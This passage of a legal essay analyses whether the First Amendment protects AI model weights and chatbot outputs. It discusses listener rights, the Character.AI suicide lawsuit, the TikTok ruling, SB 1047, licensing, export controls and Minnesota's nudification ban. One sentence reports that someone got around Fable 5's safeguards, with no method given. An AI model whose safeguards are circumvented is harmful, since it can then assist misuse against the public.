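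*Hurley* seems to me to support Barthold on guardrails but not on outputs generally. A state that ordered a developer to make its chatbot praise the governor would override the developer's choice about what the chatbot outputs. A ban on chatbots giving recipes for nerve agents would override very little, because most developers already try to block them.

Atkinson and colleagues reject protection more completely than Salib does. They argue that a model doesn't intend to communicate, so its outputs are generally not speech, and users have at best a weak right to receive them. They allow that protection is more likely when a developer directs a model toward a distinct output. But if outputs were not covered at all, a law forbidding chatbots to criticize the government would be hard to challenge, and even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree in Lawfare that courts would rightly strike it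 down. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a 2026 Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, saying that neither "everything is speech" nor its opposite is correct.

### The right to listen

An argument based on listeners' rights doesn't require identifying a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold draws on *Lamont* and similar cases to argue that people have a right to receive information whatever its source. He reasons that if the Constitution protects a reader of *Peking Review*, it must also protect a reader of a chatbot's answers.

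Salib agrees that listeners have rights but thinks they are weak when the speaker has none. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit to the country. The speaker had no First Amendment rights, so the case concerned only the academics' wish to hear him, and the Court upheld the refusal without applying strict scrutiny. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court also upheld a California rule that let prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular inmates. Salib infers that the government may restrict AI outputs if it has a legitimate reason that is not a pretext. He reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing political dissidents to identify themselves.

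The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that *Kleindienst* is really about immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which a union organizer who had speech rights because he was already in the United States won much stronger protection against deportation. The comparison supports Salib's distinction between speakers and listeners, but it doesn't show how weak listeners' rights would be outside immigration. *Pell* doesn't show this either, because courts also defer to prison officials.

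*Kleindienst* is also an awkward model because the statute in that case excluded people for advocating communism, which is viewpoint discrimination. If courts reviewed chatbot rules as leniently, a state might be able to ban a political opinion from chatbot outputs, which Salib does not want. A court could accept that no one with rights is speaking through a chatbot and still give its users more protection than *Kleindienst* gave the academics.

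### What the court in *Garcia* declined to hold

A federal court in Florida considered some of these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in 2024 after long involvement with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* queen. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

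Conway ruled in May 2025 that the companies could assert their users' rights, much as a beer seller had once asserted the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The companies had compared the chatbot to video games and social media but, in her view, had not explained the relevant similarities. She also drew on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a person makes any expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

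Conway therefore postponed deciding whether chatbot output is speech and let most of the lawsuit continue. Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought even postponing the question was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. But he also criticized the defense for relying on listeners' rights without identifying the speaker, which he thought gave up some of its best arguments. Barrett had only raised questions, and they were about moderating posts rather than writing answers.

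No later ruling in the case resolved the question. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

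Other courts may also answer this question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense in her suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. In Minnesota, xAI has challenged a state ban on "nudification" technology, which alters pictures to undress the people in them. Masnick and Gellis have followed that case in *Strict scrutiny*. It may be more useful to legislators because it challenges a statute on what AI systems may produce, while the widow's suit seeks damages.

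### How a right to outputs could protect weights

If the First Amendment covers a model's outputs, it could also cover restrictions on the weights, even if weights are not speech. Rozenshtein acknowledges that restrictions on distributing weights may violate users' rights if they stop people from using a model. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold cites. Los Angeles had held a bookseller responsible for an obscene book whether or not he knew what was in it. The Court objected that he would then stock fewer books, which would limit what the public could read. On this view, a developer could challenge a ban on publishing weights without proving that the weights themselves are speech.

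Rozenshtein doubts that the argument would get far, because most people use models that run on a company's computers and never need the weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise accepts that listeners may have rights in outputs but treats the sharing of weights as conduct. But someone who needs the weights does not lose their claim just because most users don't need them. The provider of a hosted model can change its answers or withdraw it, as Anthropic's customers discovered when the export controls took effect. A person who has downloaded the weights can keep using the same model in private and can modify it to discuss subjects that hosted models refuse to discuss. The availability of hosted models bears more on how much a ban burdens speech than on whether the First Amendment applies.

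Rozenshtein mentions one other way the First Amendment could cover model weights. Someone might release weights as a protest against AI regulation, so that the release carries a message whatever the file contains. The First Amendment would then apply for the same reason it might have protected O'Brien when he burned his draft card, and a court would review the restriction under the O'Brien test.

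## Would limits on weights or outputs survive the O'Brien test?

If a court holds, or assumes without deciding, that the First Amendment covers model weights or chatbot outputs, the government must justify its rule. Whether it succeeds depends heavily on the kind of rule, which might ban the release of dangerous weights, require permission before release, control exports or limit what a chatbot may produce. Some of these rules might not qualify for O'Brien's fairly lenient review.

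### The TikTok ruling

The best recent guide to how the U.S. Supreme Court treats a national-security law on technology is *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In 2024 Congress made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work, and TikTok collected personal data from about 170 million American users. TikTok and two groups of its users sued, and every justice voted to uphold the law.

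The Court doubted that the First Amendment applied, because the law regulated who controlled a company, but it assumed that it did without deciding the question. Justice Sotomayor thought the precedents left no doubt that it applied. The Court then found the law content-neutral. Congress had singled out TikTok because of China's power over its owner, and the aim of keeping Americans' data from China was unrelated to what the videos showed. TikTok could not have escaped the law by changing its speech.

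So the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court replied that Congress may act on forecasts, especially about national security, and that a reasonable inference from substantial evidence was enough even if China had never taken the data. The challengers objected that other apps collect just as much, and the Court answered that the government need not solve a whole problem at once. The challengers also proposed milder rules, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. The Court, citing *Ward*, left that choice to the government and noted that the ban was conditional, because TikTok could keep operating after a sale.

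A government lawyer defending an AI law would quote much of this. But the Court decided the case only a month after taking it, called its holding narrow, and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral.

The government also defended the law as a way to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans see, which arguably concerns content. The Court did not decide which standard applies to a law with both content-based and content-neutral justifications, because it was satisfied that Congress would have passed this one to protect data alone. Legislators who defend a limit on weights by citing both bioweapons and political disinformation would invite a dispute over that question.

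### A ban on releasing hazardous weights

California's legislature passed a bill of roughly this kind, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extreme capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against misuse. Such precautions are hard to maintain once anyone can download and modify a model, so the bill would in practice have stopped the open release of models that developers could not certify.

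Before the veto, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the bill would survive intermediate scrutiny. Preventing catastrophes is a substantial interest, since the Court has accepted interests as modest as preventing petty crime. The bill restricted weights for what they enable, not for what they express, and only when a developer could not vouch for the model's safety. They would expect a different result if officials rejected certifications unread or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. But they think a genuine safety test would be valid even if it kept frontier models off the market, just as a burn ban in a dry year is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

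They argue persuasively that the interest is important, but they say little about how well the ban would serve it. Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic, arguing in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. No court has applied O'Brien's four parts to such a ban, so the analysis below is a new application of the precedents, and it goes further than the three scholars did.

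Congress would easily meet the first part of the test, constitutional power, because it may regulate interstate and foreign commerce. A state has broad power to protect public safety, but it would be at a disadvantage later in the test because the Court in *TikTok* deferred to the federal government's judgments about national security and foreign policy.

Under the second part of the test, the ban must further the government's interest, and the main difficulty is foreign models. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that even skeptical observers rated it close to the best public models of early 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October, and its weights became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A US developer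 could argue that banning its own release would not relieve the harm directly and materially, as *Turner* requires, because an attacker can download the Chinese model instead.

The government would answer, as in *TikTok*, that it need not solve the whole problem at once, but that is only a partial answer. Selling TikTok would have protected the data it collected, regardless of what other apps did. An attacker, however, needs only one capable model, so stopping one more release protects hardly anyone if equally dangerous weights are already public.

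The benefit of a ban therefore depends on how much more dangerous the model a US developer wants to release is than any model that people can already download. If it is more dangerous, the ban delays the spread of the extra capability, and the government can argue that it would achieve its interest less effectively without the ban. *Albertini* and *Ward* require little more than that. Gorsuch conceded in *TikTok* that a determined adversary might replace one lost surveillance app with another, but he still voted to uphold the law. A statute that exempted models no more dangerous than those already public would be much easier to defend than one with a fixed threshold, which foreign developers could exceed within months.

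The third part, whether the interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, depends on how the model does harm. A model that breaks into a computer network by itself resembles DeCSS, the DVD program in *Corley*, because nobody has to learn anything for it to do harm. A model that teaches someone to grow a pathogen does harm only if that person understands the advice and acts on it. That is closer to the advice in *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the Court refused to apply O'Brien. The case for intermediate scrutiny is therefore stronger for a ban justified by the risk of cyberattacks than for one justified by the risk of weapons recipes, even if people fear the recipes more.

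A challenger could find further support in *TikTok*. The Court contrasted the TikTok law with laws that regulate speech by its "function or purpose", and said the law's neutrality was confirmed by the fact that TikTok could not avoid it by changing its speech. A developer, however, can avoid a ban on hazardous capabilities by changing the model. The government's best reply is that the change concerns what the model can do, not what anyone says with it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court explained that regulating speech by its "function or purpose" is suspect when that serves as a proxy for regulating its subject matter. A test of whether a model can take over a server is not an obvious proxy for any subject.

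If a judge applied strict scrutiny, the government would cite *Humanitarian Law Project*, where it won under that standard. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also suggest that hazardous capabilities would fall within the exceptions for speech that is integral to crime or materially assists terrorists. This conclusion seems premature for open weights. The material-support law covered help that people gave to terrorist groups or coordinated with them, but not independent speech, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with such a group.

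Under the fourth part of the test, courts consider whether a narrower rule would do. A challenger might propose a law that permits release if developers first remove cyberattack material from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this to limit misuse, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so on these numbers the narrower law would accomplish little, and the government could fairly say that a ban would work better.

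Still, this was one company's attempt to reduce one hazard, and removal might work better for knowledge of pathogens than for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts lost because it had not considered milder measures that had worked elsewhere, and the Court in *TikTok* distinguished that case instead of overruling it. If developers show that they can reliably remove a hazardous capability, a ban that makes no allowance for doing so would be vulnerable. SB 1047's certification would have helped the bill here because it gave developers a way to avoid the restriction, as the option of a sale did for TikTok. A flat ban on open weights above a certain size would stop many harmless releases and would probably fail the fourth part of the test.

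### Permission before release

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Like the other major federal proposals, it would put a regulator in the Commerce Department.

Passing the O'Brien test may not be enough for a licensing scheme to survive. A court that considers weights speech could also require the procedural safeguards from *Freedman*, which the encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked.

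To avoid *Freedman*'s requirements, the government would cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for park events with more than fifty people. The Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s procedures apply to schemes that censor content, not to a neutral rule about sharing a park. The city still needed standards definite enough to limit officials' discretion and allow a court to review their decisions. An AI regulator would argue that it too is neutral, because it tests for dangerous capabilities and does not judge ideas. The comparison is imperfect because Chicago's officials did not need to know what anyone planned to say, while a regulator would test a language model largely by reading its answers.

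Courts have occasionally allowed prior restraints on dangerous technical information. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order. The case gives regulators some support, but it involved a weapon that already existed and whose effects were not in doubt. The order also had the same practical problem as a ban on weights, since suppressing one publication is pointless once similar material has appeared elsewhere.

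Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, directly addresses licensing. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the work, which exists in differing versions from September and December 2025. In the September version, Mark concludes that any First Amendment protection for a model's algorithms or outputs does not rule out regulation, but that the government must implement it carefully. He adds that due process, separately from the First Amendment, requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model. The institute describes the analysis on its page as a starting point.

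In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime even so. This is sensible, because the safeguards are a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole scheme. Congress could publish the criteria for refusing a license, set a deadline for decisions, require written reasons and let developers quickly challenge a refusal in court. These safeguards would also make it harder for officials to use the scheme against a company whose politics they disliked.

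### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of advanced closed models under export control but exempted published weights. The essay *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this exemption to guarding a factory while the blueprints are online, and argues that First Amendment protections for code create "genuine constitutional barriers" to restricting published weights. That overstates the precedents, since *Bernstein* is not binding and Corley lost. But the exemption did avoid the hardest First Amendment question. Sending secret weights to a foreign customer is a private transfer, whereas a ban on publishing weights would also keep them from American readers and users.

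The distinction also has a practical basis. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went beyond weights, sending Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could access the company's hosted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

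The order may have been unlawful for reasons unrelated to speech. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on many of its answers, a technique called distillation. But the same rules do not treat giving someone object code as such a release, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with much work. Judges generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on the statute, so a court might have struck down the order without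 addressing the First Amendment.

If a court had applied O'Brien, the government's failure to explain its concern publicly would have been a serious weakness, although Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In *TikTok*, the Court relied on the public record and did not consider the government's classified evidence. The order's breadth would have been another problem. Foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Court repeated in *TikTok*, but the shutdown also affected Americans.

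One affected company was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose legal software company that depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing in part that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from certain sanctions powers. Legion dropped the suit after the models became available again on July 1, so no court decided whether hosted access is an export or whether the First Amendment limits such an order.

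### Rules on what a model may produce

A rule on outputs may regulate what a model does or what it tells people. A law against letting an AI agent break into a bank's computers regulates an act, and the agent's commands to the machine need no protection as speech. A law against chatbots discussing an election, however, targets a topic and would normally face strict scrutiny. *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that strict scrutiny would also typically apply to legal claims that look neutral but that a court cannot resolve without considering what the speech conveyed.

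In 2024, California passed a law against "deceptive" digitally altered content about political candidates. A judge blocked it two weeks after it took effect, according to FIRE, a free-speech group. A ban on giving out recipes for nerve agents is harder to classify. It singles out a subject but takes no side in any debate, so it might benefit from Justice Kagan's suggestion in *Chiles* that content-based laws do not always need strict scrutiny. It might also survive strict scrutiny, given how much is at stake.

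The main test of an output rule is now Minnesota's ban on nudification, which the state enacted on May 7, 2026, with one legislator voting against it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Companies risk penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban".

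On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not shown irreparable harm and did not decide the First Amendment question. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company with a genuine fear of such harm would have sued sooner. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, but its one-sentence order gave no reasons and so reveals little about the merits. The appeal was still pending in early November. In February the Eighth Circuit had refused to block a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

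xAI has a good argument that the law is content-based, since nobody can tell whether an image breaks it without looking at what the image shows. Minnesota can reply that much of the material is unprotected. Its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* emphasizes child sexual abuse material, which the First Amendment does not protect. For images of adults the state may have to satisfy strict scrutiny, but that is not hopeless. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent and upheld it.

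The law in *Casillas* punished people who intentionally shared an image, while the nudification law makes a company liable for what its users generate. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes it as a strict-liability law, under which a company can be liable without knowing or intending anything wrong, and expects that the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires. *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case, is an obvious precedent for xAI. A company that faces a $500,000 penalty for every nudified image that gets past its filters may also block swimsuit photos, medical illustrations and paintings. Minnesota could reduce that risk by penalizing only companies that know their tools produce nudified images and fail to take reasonable steps to stop them.
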